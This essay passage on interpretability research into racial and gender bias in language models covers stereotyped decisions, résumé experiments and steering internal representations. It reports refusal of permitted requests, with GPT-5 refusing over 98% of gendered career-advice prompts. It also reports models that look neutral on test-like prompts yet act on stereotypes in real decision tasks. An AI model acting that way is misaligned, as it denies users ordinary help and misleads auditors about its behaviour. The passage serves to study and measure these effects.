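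The practical argument for looking inside a model is that even-handed output on one test may not last. According to *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), safety-trained models were close to neutral when asked to compare sentences in a way that resembled a bias test. In a decision task, they refused 16% of the prompts and chose the stereotyped option in 98% of the rest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". When its stored memory mentioned only a sport associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases, and the text gives 62.5% for sports associated with women. (A figure caption suggests that the 62.5% counts stereotypically female jobs instead, which would make the gap larger.)

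Karvonen and Marks also provide causal evidence that internal differences can affect decisions. They removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black university such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown. This was enough to bias the models, which an auditor who had tested only the simple prompts would have had no reason to expect. Neutralising the race direction inside the models greatly reduced the bias.

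Not every internal trace of race in a language model is a bias. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that neurons associated with racial groups responded to countries, languages and surnames as well as to offensive terms. Much of this is ordinary knowledge that a model needs. Sun and colleagues even reduced stereotyping by strengthening the racial meaning of "black" and "white" in a model's internal representations.

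A model's lower estimate of someone's competence is more suspicious than its record of their race, because the estimate is a judgement about the person and could affect many different tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes biases inside a model as latent. Researchers can measure them directly, but they cause harm only when someone adapts the model and uses it. On this view, Fuentes and Mueller have found a possible source of unfair treatment, and its importance depends on whether differences of the size they measured can change a decision.

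Researchers could test this by steering with much smaller amounts. They could take résumés that a model barely accepts or rejects, shift the expertise score by the actual gap between two groups, and count how many decisions change.
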